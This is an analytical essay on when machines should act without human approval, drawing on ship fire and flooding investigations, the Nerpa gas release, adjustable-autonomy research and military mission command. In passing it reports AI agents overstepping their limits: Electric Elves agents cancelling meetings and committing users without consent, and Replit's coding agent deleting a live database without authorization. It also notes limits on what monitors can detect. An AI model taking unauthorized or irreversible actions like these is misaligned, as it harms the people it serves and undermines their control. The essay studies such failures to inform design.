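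Many sailors assumed that the base firefighters had taken over, and someone entered this in the engineering log as fact at 9:30. The base firefighters received little direction from the ship's crew and worked on their own. City firefighters had a separate commander, and people on the pier thought the city and base radios were incompatible, though dispatchers later said the two could be linked. After the base firefighters started down towards the fire, the crew sent no more hose teams that morning.

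The admirals had a similar dispute later in the day. In Defense News' *New details emerge about the 2020 Bonhomme Richard fire*, Vice Admiral Richard Brown, then head of Naval Surface Forces, says he called Rear Admiral Philip Sobeck at about 11 a.m. and urged him to go to the pier and lead, though Brown acknowledged being outside Sobeck's chain of command. By Brown's account, Vice Admiral Scott Conn of 3rd Fleet refused to take command early that afternoon because the ship was in maintenance, and Brown then put Sobeck in charge with the approval of the Pacific Fleet's commander. U.S. Navy investigators found that Brown had told Sobeck to take control, but that Sobeck had assured the captain that command of the ship and the firefighting was still the captain's.

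Conn later led the investigation, which named Brown among those who had contributed to the loss. Brown called it "fatally defective" because the investigators had never interviewed him and had left out much of how command broke down. The Navy replied that the investigators had used his emailed answers to their questions. It also said that its policies, though "not fully consistent", placed responsibility on the administrative chain of command, which included Brown, and not on 3rd Fleet.

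Brown's objection deserves some weight because Conn had a personal stake in how the report treated 3rd Fleet's role. But Brown first called Sobeck after the explosion and more than an hour after the pumps stopped, so even immediate agreement among the admirals would have come too late to affect the use of the foam.

### Why the Helge Ingstad's crew left the doors open

At 4:01 a.m. on 8 November 2018, the frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS in a Norwegian fjord. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021) describes damage along 46 metres of the ship's side, including severed cables, wrecked control panels and a broken sea-water main. Most of the 137 people aboard had been asleep. Alarms were sounding all over the ship, nobody knew whether anyone had died, and the bridge crew believed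 they could not control the steering or propulsion. About ten minutes later the frigate ran aground.

Water entered several compartments through the damaged side and later reached the gear room through the hollow propeller shafts. The officers concluded that the ship was lost and evacuated everyone, with only seven minor injuries. But they left open doors, hatches and other openings that the crew should have closed to keep the ship afloat. The investigators calculated that closing these openings, which they call shutting down the ship, could have prevented the sinking. Leaving them open would have sunk the frigate even without the grounding or the flooding through the shafts.

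The crew left the doors and hatches open partly because hoses and cables for the portable pumps ran through them, so closing the ship would have interfered with pumping. They had little basis for judging whether closing the openings mattered more. Only two of them had in-depth knowledge of stability, which determines whether a damaged ship will stay upright and afloat. They had no working stability calculator, and their printed chart was a poor guide for a damaged ship.

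The pumping that the crew were protecting was unlikely to succeed. Several valves in the bilge system, which pumps water out of the bottom of the ship, did not seal properly, and the crew could hardly have found this out during the emergency. Even if the system had worked well, the flooding would eventually have overwhelmed it.

People ashore had the necessary knowledge, but it reached the ship too late. The navy's crisis team lacked expertise in ship stability. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that the Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency, which looks after the navy's equipment, had such experts. However, they arrived late and worked poorly with the crisis team because the two organisations had not coordinated their emergency plans. The officers therefore had to decide without useful advice that a higher tier could have given them.

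Although the investigators found that a shutdown could have saved the ship, they considered the decision to evacuate understandable, given what the crew knew and the danger to life. An officer who believes a ship is sinking and cannot check has good reason to get people off it. The navy is harder to excuse, because it had not taught its crews how important it was to close the ship before evacuating.

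### Four causes that look alike from outside

An outsider looking at either ship would see people in charge who did not use a measure that might have saved the ship. Their reasons matter because different reasons call for different remedies.

| Cause | Bonhomme Richard | Helge Ingstad | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority: the person needs permission and lacks it | Possibly the sailor who asked to use the foam | No sign of it | Delegation or pre-authorization |
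| Uncertain authority: people cannot tell who should decide | The crew sent no more hose teams because many thought the fire department had taken over | No sign that it affected the doors | One agreed commander, and joint drills |
| No knowledge of the control or what it does | Few sailors knew where the foam buttons were or which ones worked | Few of the crew understood what closing the ship would achieve | Training and better displays |
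| Equipment not ready | Dead foam buttons, missing hoses, no backup power | Leaking bilge valves, no working stability calculator | Maintenance and honest testing |

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have happened if the person on the spot had had written permission to act. On the frigate, nothing would have changed, because the officers already had permission. On the Bonhomme Richard, the foam operator might have gone to a conflagration station and pressed a button that did not work.

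One cause can also be mistaken for another. If the duty officer did refuse the request for foam, the refusal would look like a problem of authority, but the officer may have refused because they believed the system was broken. Similarly, a captain who trusts a false maintenance record has full authority over the system, but parts of it do not work as recorded.

The power cut shows that people with authority can also do harm when they do not know what their decisions will affect. If the duty officer's recollection is right, someone authorised to cut the power did so for a sensible reason, without realising that it would stop the pumps. Delegating that decision to a junior sailor would not have made it safer unless the sailor knew what else was on the circuit.

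### Would automatic activation have saved either ship?

The case for automation on the Bonhomme Richard seems strong at first. The watch supervisor said that fire alarms for the lower hold went off in the control room at about the time the first report of smoke arrived. A computer acting on those alarms could have released the foam by about 8:20, nearly an hour and a half before the pumps lost power, without anyone having to find a hidden button or work out who was in command. On a well-maintained ship, this might well have contained the fire, as early water mist often did in the DC-ARM trials.

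The actual ship was not ready for this. If the computer had sent its command through the control-room panel, the disconnected cable would have blocked it. The two working foam stations normally covered only the port side of part of the hold, but two sailors reported seeing the fire's glow against the starboard side. On 2 July the crew had also put both stations into a mode that circulates the foam concentrate without releasing it, and the log does not record whether anyone changed them back.

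An automatic foam system might also have been off, since it could easily have been shut down while contractors were working in the hold. The crew had taken the ship's halon systems, which put out fires with gas, out of service in February 2019, and they were still off on the day of the fire. For this ship, an automatic self-test that reported dead buttons and closed valves to the captain would probably have been more useful than automatic activation. The dry mist pipe on the Shadwell was a small example of the same problem.

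To close automatically, every important door and hatch on the Helge Ingstad would have needed a motor, with power and control cables that survived the collision. Closing them all immediately could have trapped people who had been asleep below, and closing them later would have meant removing the pump hoses first. Some openings leaked even when closed, and standard tests had not found all the leaks. Even so, the investigators thought a shutdown could have saved the frigate, so closing the doors automatically after the last person had left might have worked if the hoses were out of the way.

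A working stability calculator would have been a much simpler addition. The officers would still have made the decision, but the calculator could have shown them that the open doors were more dangerous than the water they were trying to pump out.

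## Which actions should a machine take without asking first?

A machine should usually act without asking when people can easily undo a mistake and waiting would let the damage spread, as when it sprays water mist in an empty compartment. It should ask first when a mistake would be irreversible and a person can find out something its sensors cannot, such as whether anyone is still in a room it is about to fill with suffocating gas. A rough calculation shows why the machine should treat these cases differently, and it helps with the many actions in between.

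### Comparing the harm of asking with the harm of acting

The rule below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It compares approval with letting the machine act at once, using six quantities:

- q is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- d is the chance that the person reviewing it catches the mistake.
- C is the harm the wrong action does.
- H is the harm of waiting for an answer when the action is right.
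- r is the chance that the reviewer refuses a right action.
- M is the harm of refusing it.

If the machine acts at once, the expected harm from mistakes is q × C. If it asks, the reviewer prevents a share d of that harm. But the action is right with a chance of 1 − q, and then the ship either suffers the delay or, if the reviewer refuses, goes without the action altogether. Asking first is therefore better when

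q × d × C > (1 − q) × [(1 − r) × H + r × M]

The left side is the harm that asking prevents, and the right side is the harm that asking causes. In this example, one unit is the harm done by needlessly wetting a storeroom.

| | Water mist in an empty storeroom | Suffocating gas in an engine room |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance the action is wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| d, chance the reviewer catches it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
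| r, chance of refusing a right action | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C, harm of the wrong action | 1 | 10,000 |
| H, harm of waiting | 2 | 100 |
| M, harm of refusing | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harm that asking prevents | 0.08 | 800 |
| Harm that asking causes | 2.66 | 106 |

The machine should spray the mist at once but ask first about the gas, even though it is equally likely to be wrong about either. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than 79 per cent of the time about the mist, or more than about 1.5 per cent of the time about the gas.

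Reversibility matters because C is the harm that remains after people have put right what they can. An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time and has a working control to undo it. On the Shadwell, an officer saw on camera in time that the mist was spraying a room with no fire, and had a working control to stop it. If the room held electronics, and wetting them did more than about 33 times the harm of wetting the storeroom, the same rule would favour asking before releasing the mist.

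Releasing gas is irreversible because it can kill people by suffocation and because a ship may not carry enough gas to fill the engine room again. Waiting can also be irreversible, since fire damage to a compartment can't be undone. A designer who considers only whether people can undo the machine's action will therefore make it ask permission too often. H and M account for the harm that waiting can cause.

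### What changes when a higher tier decides

Sending the question to a higher tier nearly always raises H, because the request and the answer have farther to travel. It raises d only if that tier knows something useful that the lower one does not.

Suppose an engineer at the gas controls can answer quickly (H = 20) but catches only half the mistakes, because the engineer doesn't know where everyone is. Asking the engineer gives a net benefit of about 464 units. The table's figures could describe the ship's master, or captain, who waits for a headcount and catches 80 per cent. The net benefit is then about 694, so the master is the better choice despite the slower answer. If the master refers the question to the company ashore, H might rise to 300. A company that knows only what the master has told it would still catch 80 per cent, and the net benefit would fall to about 517. To be a better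 choice than the master, the company would have to catch nearly 98 per cent.

People in a distant tier of authority can sometimes provide decisive information. Stability experts ashore might have given the Helge Ingstad's officers such information about the ship's open doors, but experts ashore can't look into an engine room and count the people in it.

### The gas release on the Nerpa

On 8 November 2008, during sea trials in the Sea of Japan, the fire-suppression system of the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa released gas into the forward part of the boat when there was no fire. The gas killed 20 of the 208 people aboard and poisoned another 38, according to TASS. Seventeen of the dead were civilians from the shipyards that were testing the submarine.

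How the release began remains disputed. Prosecutors blamed a crewman on watch, who they said had pressed the buttons out of boredom. Altair's *Marynarz winien awarii na Nerpie?* (2008), a Polish report citing sources close to the military prosecutors, said he had altered the sensor readings to show 78 °C when the real temperature was 30 °C. The access codes were written in pencil on the control panels. Some Russian newspapers added that the control unit had then prompted him for permission to release the gas, and that he had given it, perhaps without realising what he was agreeing to.

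In 2011, a jury rejected the case against the crewman, finding that investigators had not proved that human action set off the system, TASS reported. The Supreme Court's military board ordered a retrial, and in April 2013 a second jury acquitted the crewman and the submarine's commander, whom prosecutors had accused of failing to train the crew properly. The commander had faced a possible ten-year sentence (The Moscow Times, *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster*, 2013). Shipyard workers had blamed the gas itself, claiming in an open letter that it contained poisonous chemicals (RIA Novosti, 2013).

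Both accounts support a check before release. There was no fire, so waiting would have done no harm, and a call to the compartment would have revealed the mistake. If the newspapers were right about the request for permission, the system did have an approval step, but d was close to zero because the person who approved the response had also supplied the false reading. A useful reviewer would have needed a separate source of information.

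Sounding the alarm and then pausing before releasing the gas might also have reduced the harm. Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reported survivors' accounts that the siren telling people to put on breathing apparatus sounded only after the gas had begun to flow. A pause after the warning would have given at least some people time to put on the apparatus, and somebody a chance to stop the release.

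The submarine normally carried a crew of 73, but it had 208 people aboard, many of them civilians. If a designer had authorised automatic release on the assumption that only a trained crew of the normal size would be aboard, that assumption would have been wrong. A pre-authorisation for a dangerous action therefore needs to specify who may be aboard as well as the required sensor readings.

### Waiting for the headcount on merchant ships

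Merchant ships commonly use carbon dioxide to put out engine-room fires. The gas works by displacing oxygen, so it can also suffocate anyone still in the room. Investigations of three fires show how masters handled the decision to release it and what harm the delay caused.

The longest wait was on the container ship MOL Prestige, off the coast of British Columbia, on 31 January 2018. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M18P0014* describes how six crew members gathered in the engine control room to deal with an alarm and smoke trapped them there. The room contained one of the carbon dioxide nozzles, and the trapped crew included the chief engineer, whose job was to release the gas on the master's order.

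The chief officer went in with breathing devices and led three of the six out, but all four suffered burns or other injuries on the way. As the fire grew, the master asked the engineers whether the crew could release the gas without affecting the control room. The three people still inside heard the discussion over the radio and panicked. One tried to escape and was badly burned. The master also consulted the ship's managers ashore, who advised trying everything else first. The lift eventually began working again, and the three escaped in it at 10:40 p.m. The crew released the gas ten minutes later, about an hour and a half after the first fire alarm.

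The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the fire had burned "unabated" during the delay. The fire damaged the main switchboard, two generators and the steel deck above the fuel tanks, and the ship needed a tow to Seattle. It is hard to know how much of this an earlier release would have prevented, because the gas system leaked. Only 174 of the 312 cylinders meant for the engine room discharged when the crew operated the remote control, and the crew had to open others by hand. All 23 people aboard survived, but an earlier release would probably have killed those in the control room.

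The master of the gas carrier Moritz Schulte faced a similar choice in Antwerp on 4 August 2020. According to the *Report on the investigation of the engine room fire and subsequent fatality* (2023) by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the alarm sounded at 9:18 a.m., and the crew soon stopped the fuel and ventilation and prepared to release carbon dioxide. But the third engineer was missing, so the master prohibited the release until somebody found him.

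The ship's search team tried three times to reach the engineer. On the third attempt they searched the area where he had last been seen and put out some of the flames with a portable extinguisher. City firefighters used a thermal camera to find him elsewhere on the same deck and brought him out at 10:21. He was still breathing, but died nine days later from the effects of the smoke. The fire was out by 10:48, and most of the damage was at one end of the engine room. The master's decision gave the engineer a chance of survival and seems to have caused only modest additional damage to the ship. A machine that released the gas in response to its smoke and heat detectors would have removed that chance.

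The response to an engine room fire on the bulk carrier Lem Verbena, in Mobile, Alabama, on 4 January 2025, combined automatic and human decisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Engine Room Fire aboard Cargo Vessel Lem Verbena* (2026) shows that the water mist started automatically within 17 seconds of the fire alarm but did not put the fire out. The crew shut off the fuel pumps and ventilation, and had accounted for everyone after about seven minutes. Two of them then tried to enter the engine room but turned back because of heat and smoke. The master decided to use carbon dioxide about 17 minutes after the alarm, and the crew counted heads again before releasing it.

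Nobody was hurt, but the damage was estimated at $5.5 million. The crew finished the headcount ten minutes before the master's decision, so it was not the main cause of the delay. They spent much of those ten minutes trying to fight the fire themselves. According to the NTSB, the master could decide quickly once that attempt failed because the crew had already sealed the room and counted everyone.

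There is no good evidence that waiting for a headcount led to a death in any of these fires, and on two of the ships an immediate release would probably have killed someone. Three fires are too few to show that waiting is always right. If a fire threatened to sink a ship far from help, the master could endanger everyone aboard by waiting to account for one person.

Releasing the gas early can also fail to put out a fire. In 2015, the crew of the fishing vessel Frederike C-2 released their gas about half an hour after the first signs of fire, but they had not sealed the engine compartment, so the gas had little effect and the boat later sank. On the cargo ship Finnmaster, a defective hose and leaks kept the carbon dioxide system from working fully, according to gCaptain.

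### Planning several handovers in advance

The rule above assumes that the machine asks once and a person answers after a known delay. In practice, the person may answer late or not at all, and the machine may be able to do something useful while it waits. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe addressed this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). "Adjustable autonomy" means that a machine can change how much it decides for itself as circumstances change.

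One test case was Electric Elves, a system that helped a research group at the University of Southern California run its meetings. Each member had a software agent called Friday. If a member seemed likely to be late, Friday had to decide whether to ask that person what to do, postpone the meeting or tell the others that the person was not coming.

In the original design, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer. While it waited, the other people sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone, but this caused new problems. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the user didn't answer in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.

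The researchers replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of handovers, which may also include steps to gain time. They call this a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. (H here stands for the human, not the harm of waiting.) D stands for a step that changes the deadline, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. HDA therefore means asking the person, postponing the meeting if no answer comes, and letting the agent decide if there is still no answer.

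To compare such plans, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is at each moment, and how the cost of waiting grows. For a plan that asks a person until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely the answer is to arrive at time t, Q is the expected quality of the decision, and W(t) is the harm from having waited until then. The integral adds up the value over all the times at which the person might answer, and the remaining term covers the case where no answer arrives. Changing the deadline carries a fixed penalty but makes W grow as though it were earlier. W stops growing at a final deadline, which corresponds roughly to the end of a time budget.

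No sequence is best in all conditions. Scerri and colleagues compared simply asking the person with the HDA plan and found that either could do better, depending on how quickly people answered and how steeply the harm from waiting rose. They also found that the agent made more decisions itself when the penalty for changing a deadline was very low or very high than when it was in between.

In a ship's engine room, stopping the fuel, closing the vents and spraying mist all slow a fire while the master counts the crew. If these steps cut the harm of waiting in the gas example from 100 units to 40, the harm caused by asking would fall from 106 to about 53. The machine could take these steps without permission and still ask before releasing the gas, although it would need to check whether anyone inside depended on the ventilation.

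The research group used Electric Elves for more than six months. For several of those months, the planning method ran around the clock and made many thousands of decisions about when to ask, act or postpone. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, and the agents often made several handovers when a user did not respond. This is good evidence that such planning can work daily with busy people, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because the worst outcome was a badly managed meeting and the users included the developers. Some users wanted firmer control than the calculation gave them, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or insist on being asked.

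According to Mirsky and colleagues, later researchers extended the method to time-critical actions and to actions that people can interrupt. They argue that today's AI agents need it extended further, because an agent working through software tools may lack information about what an action will do, whether anyone can reverse it, or whether the person it needs is available. The agent also has to allow for the possibility that an action is already under way when the person's answer arrives. They add that asking about everything would not solve the problem, because repeated requests for approval become a burden.

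Judging each action separately can miss harm that accumulates, as it did with the meeting that moved fifty times. Each five-minute delay did little harm and was easy to justify, but together they were a serious nuisance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many steps an AI agent should take between checks. If each step is correct with probability p, and the whole run must be correct with probability at least τ, the longest permissible run is ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 steps. The paper also recommends a check before any irreversible step, however recent the last check was. One of its examples is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database without authorization while code changes were forbidden.

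### Unknown odds, unequal harms and shared faults

Nobody knows the true value of q in an emergency that has never happened before, but often a designer needs to know only whether it is above or below a threshold. In the mist example, acting is better unless the machine is wrong nearly four times in five, and a fire detector that unreliable would not be worth installing. In the gas example, asking is better unless the chance of error is below 1.5 per cent, and no master could believe it was that low while a crew member was missing. For actions nearer the threshold, reasonable estimates of q will give opposite answers, so the calculation is little help in deciding. A fixed prohibition, such as never releasing gas without a headcount, then has the advantage of not depending on anyone's estimate. The Electric Elves users wanted something similar for decisions with much lower stakes.

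The calculation also adds together harms that fall on different people. On the MOL Prestige, waiting put the owner's ship at risk, while releasing the gas would have put three trapped people at risk. Waiting also endangered anyone who went in to rescue them, and several crew members refused to go. Choosing common units doesn't determine how much risk one person should bear for another. Similarly, Mirsky and colleagues warn that when an AI agent serves several people, a single combined recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. Designers can at least list the harms to each group separately and leave any decision to sacrifice one group for another to an accountable person. The merchant ships effectively did this by leaving the decision to the master.

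Errors that many machines share are harder to deal with. Suppose twenty mist controllers each have a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm. On average two will be wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, all twenty almost certainly won't be wrong together, but if they all come from one software fault, the chance of that is one in ten. Spraying twenty rooms at once could do far more than twenty times the harm of spraying one, because the mist might run short where there was a real fire. One remedy is to let the machines spray a few rooms without asking and require approval for more, though in a large fire they could reach that limit just when speed matters most.

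Adding more automatic checks may not help. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave an identical record inside a system, no number of monitors that read only that record can reliably tell them apart. For example, an empty burning engine room and an occupied one may produce the same smoke and heat readings. A headcount can distinguish them because it adds information the detectors don't collect. The same limit applies to a human reviewer who sees only the machine's display, so how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes depends partly on what else they can see.

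## What does mission command say about acting without orders, and does it apply to machines?

Many armies use mission command to prepare officers for situations that nobody foresaw and that rules like those for water mist or suffocating gas therefore don't cover. Such situations are common in battle, and sometimes officers can't reach anyone to ask. The superior sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risks beforehand, and a subordinate who loses contact must keep pursuing the purpose within those limits. A machine can carry limits and pre-authorizations into an emergency in much the same way. But the doctrine also depends heavily on subordinates recognising when their orders no longer make sense, and it is harder to be confident that a machine will do this.

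### From Prussia to the current manuals

After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers reconsidered how to command large armies over long distances. Officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and could respond sooner if they did not have to ask first. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted orders to give the objective and leave the tactical details to subordinates. He warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on more of other people's work than one person can do. The German army wrote this approach, called Auftragstaktik or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888.

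American field regulations of 1905 gave similar advice. The sender was to avoid detailed instructions if an order would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change before it arrived.

This history comes mostly from the U.S. Army's own manual, *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), and an army writing about its own doctrine is likely to favour the successes. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes more mixed origins. After the Second World War, for example, some American generals took their model from German forces that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. Interest revived in 2012, after central control had failed to keep up with events in Iraq and Afghanistan.

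The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 still appears to be in force in 2026. In *Data Defeat*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Culbreth (2026) treats it as the Army's principal manual on command and control. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) makes mission command one of four key tenets and summarises it as centralised intent and decentralised execution. NATO updated its guidance on mission command in *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025).

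### What the seven principles require

The U.S. Army lists seven principles, and each makes demands on both sides.

| Principle | What the superior must do | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Train people, keep assessing them and delegate accordingly | Master the job, partly through private study |
| Mutual trust | Support the decisions of subordinates who have shown good judgement | Earn that support through conduct and skill |
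| Shared understanding | Pass information down and listen to disagreement | Speak frankly, even to contradict a senior officer |
| Commander's intent | Personally write a short statement of purpose, key tasks and end state | Know the intent of commanders two levels up |
| Mission orders | State the result and provide the resources, leaving the method open | Choose the method and answer for the choice |
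| Disciplined initiative | Tolerate honest mistakes in training | Follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act and report |
| Risk acceptance | Decide which risks are worth taking, and avoid gambles | Manage those risks and act despite uncertainty |

A commander's intent should be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember without the written order, because they may not be able to reach the document in an emergency.

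### When nobody answers

Subordinates whose orders no longer fit the situation should contact the commander if there is time, so that the commander can weigh the effect on other units and send support. If they can't get through, or the opportunity will pass first, they must depart from their orders. The U.S. Army describes initiative in these conditions as "required, not just permitted". The subordinate has to judge whether the action serves the commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. A subordinate who is unsure whether to call or act should act, if the action is within that intent.

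Even when the radio works, the Army wants subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This is authority by veto, which navies call command by negation. If the radio fails, the subordinate carries on, as a machine under veto would, but the commander can no longer object.

Intent gives a subordinate much more freedom than pre-authorization does, because it specifies a result and lets the subordinate choose the action, possibly one the superior never considered.

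The Army's example of acting without orders is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked nearby enemy forces rather than spend hours trying to regroup. They cut communication lines and blocked roads, and German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the true figure.

In Sicily, troops could act without coordinating and still be useful, because almost any enemy position was worth attacking. Uncoordinated action is riskier on a burning ship, where hose teams share one fire main and a team that opens another hydrant may take water from a team it can't see. Orders to hose teams therefore need tighter limits.

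### An order for a repair party

Suppose a missile has hit a frigate and the captain expects the telephone lines to fail. A detailed order to the forward repair party might be to take two hoses to the second-deck passageway and cool the wall of the operations room. An order in the style of mission command could read as follows (the ship and the details are invented):

- Purpose: keep the ship able to defend itself until the air attack ends.
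- End state: the fire has spread no farther than the three compartments now burning, and the operations room is still usable.
- Limits: use no more than two hydrants, because the after repair party needs the pressure. Do not flood the magazine without the captain's order.
- Accepted risk: the loss of the communications centre, and water damage to offices and stores.
- If contact fails: carry on, and send a runner every ten minutes.

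Five minutes later the line fails, and the party finds the passageway blocked. The detailed order is now useless. The second order lets the party leader cool the operations room from the deck above, soaking an office on the way, because the captain has already accepted that loss. The leader leaves a third hydrant shut, although it would help.

Then the magazine wall begins to heat up. The leader is not allowed to flood the magazine, so the party cools the wall and sends a runner to the captain. If the runner needs six minutes and the magazine will explode in four, obeying the captain's limit could destroy the ship. The captain could have prevented this by authorizing the leader in advance to flood the magazine if the wall reached a stated temperature and no answer came within two minutes. Anyone writing such an order has to decide, for each dangerous action, whether the leader should treat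 silence as a yes or a no.

The leader should also repeat the order back in different words while communications still work. In 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant told General William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied with a conclusion he had drawn himself, that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his task served the whole campaign.

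### Is it better to delegate by default?

*The Trouble with Mission Command*, a 2017 article by Hill and Niemi in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, accepts mission command for units that have lost contact but objects to treating it as the best way to command in general.

They argue from history that tight control has often won. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple, both close infantry formations, would have fallen apart if their soldiers had made independent decisions. In early modern Europe, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus succeeded with drilled musketeers under closer control from above. These examples are as selective as the Army's, but they are enough to refute a general rule against tight control.

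Hill and Niemi also dispute the logic of mission command. Its supporters argue that war is unpredictable, that faster decisions bring an advantage, and that the people at the front know most about what is happening. Hill and Niemi accept the first point but reply that speed helps only when the decision is good, and that General Custer decided quickly before his defeat at the Little Bighorn. The Roman general Fabius, by contrast, saved Rome from Hannibal by avoiding battle and drawing out the war. Sensors also now let a distant headquarters see much of what the front line sees, and sometimes more. Hill and Niemi think the scarce thing is an understanding of why events are happening and what to do about them. The person who has it may be a staff officer far away. The crew of Apollo 13, for example, needed engineers on the ground to work out how to improvise an air filter.

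Under a proposed model called "flexive command", each decision goes to whoever can make the best choice in time. Decisions move up the hierarchy when political stakes are high or technical problems are difficult, and down when communications are poor, speed is needed or many operations run at once. Both pressures applied to the frigate Helge Ingstad, because experts ashore understood its stability better than its officers did, but their advice came too late.

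The 2019 manual addresses much of this criticism, whether or not its writers had the article in mind. It defines mission command as delegation "appropriate to the situation", with tighter control when troops are poorly trained, the law is unclear or several units must act together, as in a river crossing. The Army had also been using "mission command" for several different things, and *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presents the new edition as a response to lessons learned since 2012. But the manual repeats a claim that Hill and Niemi had called misleading, that "the patterns of military history" favour mission command.

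Other defenders argue that the Army has hardly practised mission command, even though it teaches it. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, quotes senior officers who complained in 2019 that bureaucracy on home bases was often at odds with the doctrine. Lack of practice may explain disappointing results, but that explanation would also make the doctrine hard to refute.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do by default. Under flexive command, someone has to compare what people at different levels understand, which takes time and communications. In an emergency without either, the person at the scene may be the only one who can act, so the default has to favour that person. Hill and Niemi don't dispute this claim, which is much narrower than the claim that decentralisation is usually better.

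### Can a machine carry a commander's intent?

Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could express a commander's intent to a swarm of drones by stating the objective, the wider purpose, the limits and any preferences. The machine could reply with an estimate of its chance of success with the forces available. For this to work, they say, the machine and the soldier must share reference points. Officers acquire these through map exercises, war games and the study of past battles, so that a few words can convey a whole situation. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record such exercises as data for people and machines to use. They report no trial of the idea, and the condition is demanding, because getting a machine to understand a situation as the soldier does would be harder than giving it an intent.

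In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, a US National Defense University paper, Annett (2026) proposes building legal and ethical limits into a system's objectives, its interface and the thresholds at which it may escalate. Annett describes three positions for people. A human "in the loop" controls each commitment, which is close to approval. A human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, as under veto or override. A human "near the loop" shapes the intent and thresholds that the machine follows, which is most like a commander's role under mission command.

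Annett wants authority to move among these positions as the pace and the danger change, but somebody has to move it. A ship with a severed cable can't receive an instruction to switch from approval to veto, so the rule for switching has to be on board before the ship is hit.

A machine could follow parts of the repair party's order well. It could leave the third hydrant shut, and flood the magazine if the wall passed the stated temperature and two minutes went by without an answer. It might keep to these limits more reliably than a frightened person. The order's purpose is harder to convey. A captain who accepts the loss of the communications centre probably assumes that nobody is alive inside. A party leader who hears knocking from the room knows at once that the order no longer fits the situation. A controller that has only temperature sensors and a list of constraints can't detect the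 knocking, so it will let the room burn.

An engineer can add a constraint about survivors and one for each other case they think of, but initiative matters most in the cases they miss.

AI models that work with ordinary language weaken this objection. They can read an order written in prose and choose actions that nobody listed, and a model with a microphone might well understand what the knocking means. It is then hard for a commander to know beforehand whether the machine will interpret an order as the commander would in a situation that neither has met. Commanders can rely on shared schooling and months of working together to judge how an officer will interpret an order, but for a machine they have to rely mainly on tests. Testing has the advantage that engineers can run far more simulated fires than any crew can practise. But a software update can suddenly make the results out of date,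 and all copies of a model may misread an order in the same way.

Mutual trust is only partly an obstacle to applying mission command to machines. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to believe that their commander will support them, because people who fear blame hesitate to act. A machine does not need that reassurance. The obstacle is the commander's trust in the subordinate, which the Army bases on character and commitment as well as competence. Commanders care about character because they want to know how someone will behave when nobody is watching, a condition that is hard to reproduce in a test.

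A commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, so the commander remains accountable when a machine decides. Annett also insists that people stay accountable however fast the machines act. Under mission command, a human subordinate must also answer to the commander for how they used their authority, and knows this when making the decision. Replacing the subordinate with a machine removes that check and leaves only the commander to answer for the decision.

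Hill and Niemi expect autonomous weapons to move control up the hierarchy. Robots that coordinate with each other would act too fast for a nearby officer to absorb the information and intervene usefully, so the higher tier that sets their task would make the important decisions. The fire main on the Shadwell was a mild example, since people controlled it largely through their earlier choice of operating mode. The argument is weaker when damage breaks the links between the machines, because the person standing next to one machine may then be the only one who can redirect it.

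### When headquarters can see everything

Better data can weaken mission command even if every decision stays with a person. Culbreth compares a brigade headquarters, with its staff of 150, to a company commander in a basement under artillery fire. The commander has one tablet, a radio operator and two senior assistants who are probably busy with supplies and casualties. If both see the same drone video, the brigade staff can type instructions straight into the commander's device. Culbreth worries that senior officers will behave like "general squad leaders", directing small units instead of giving them an intent.

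His evidence is suggestive. In late 2025, Ukrainian defenders of Pokrovsk could watch Russian soldiers infiltrating the city but still struggled to organise a response. This supports his claim that seeing more does not bring understanding, but he does not measure how often senior officers interfere. He also develops AI tools for tactical commanders, so he has an interest in the remedy he recommends.

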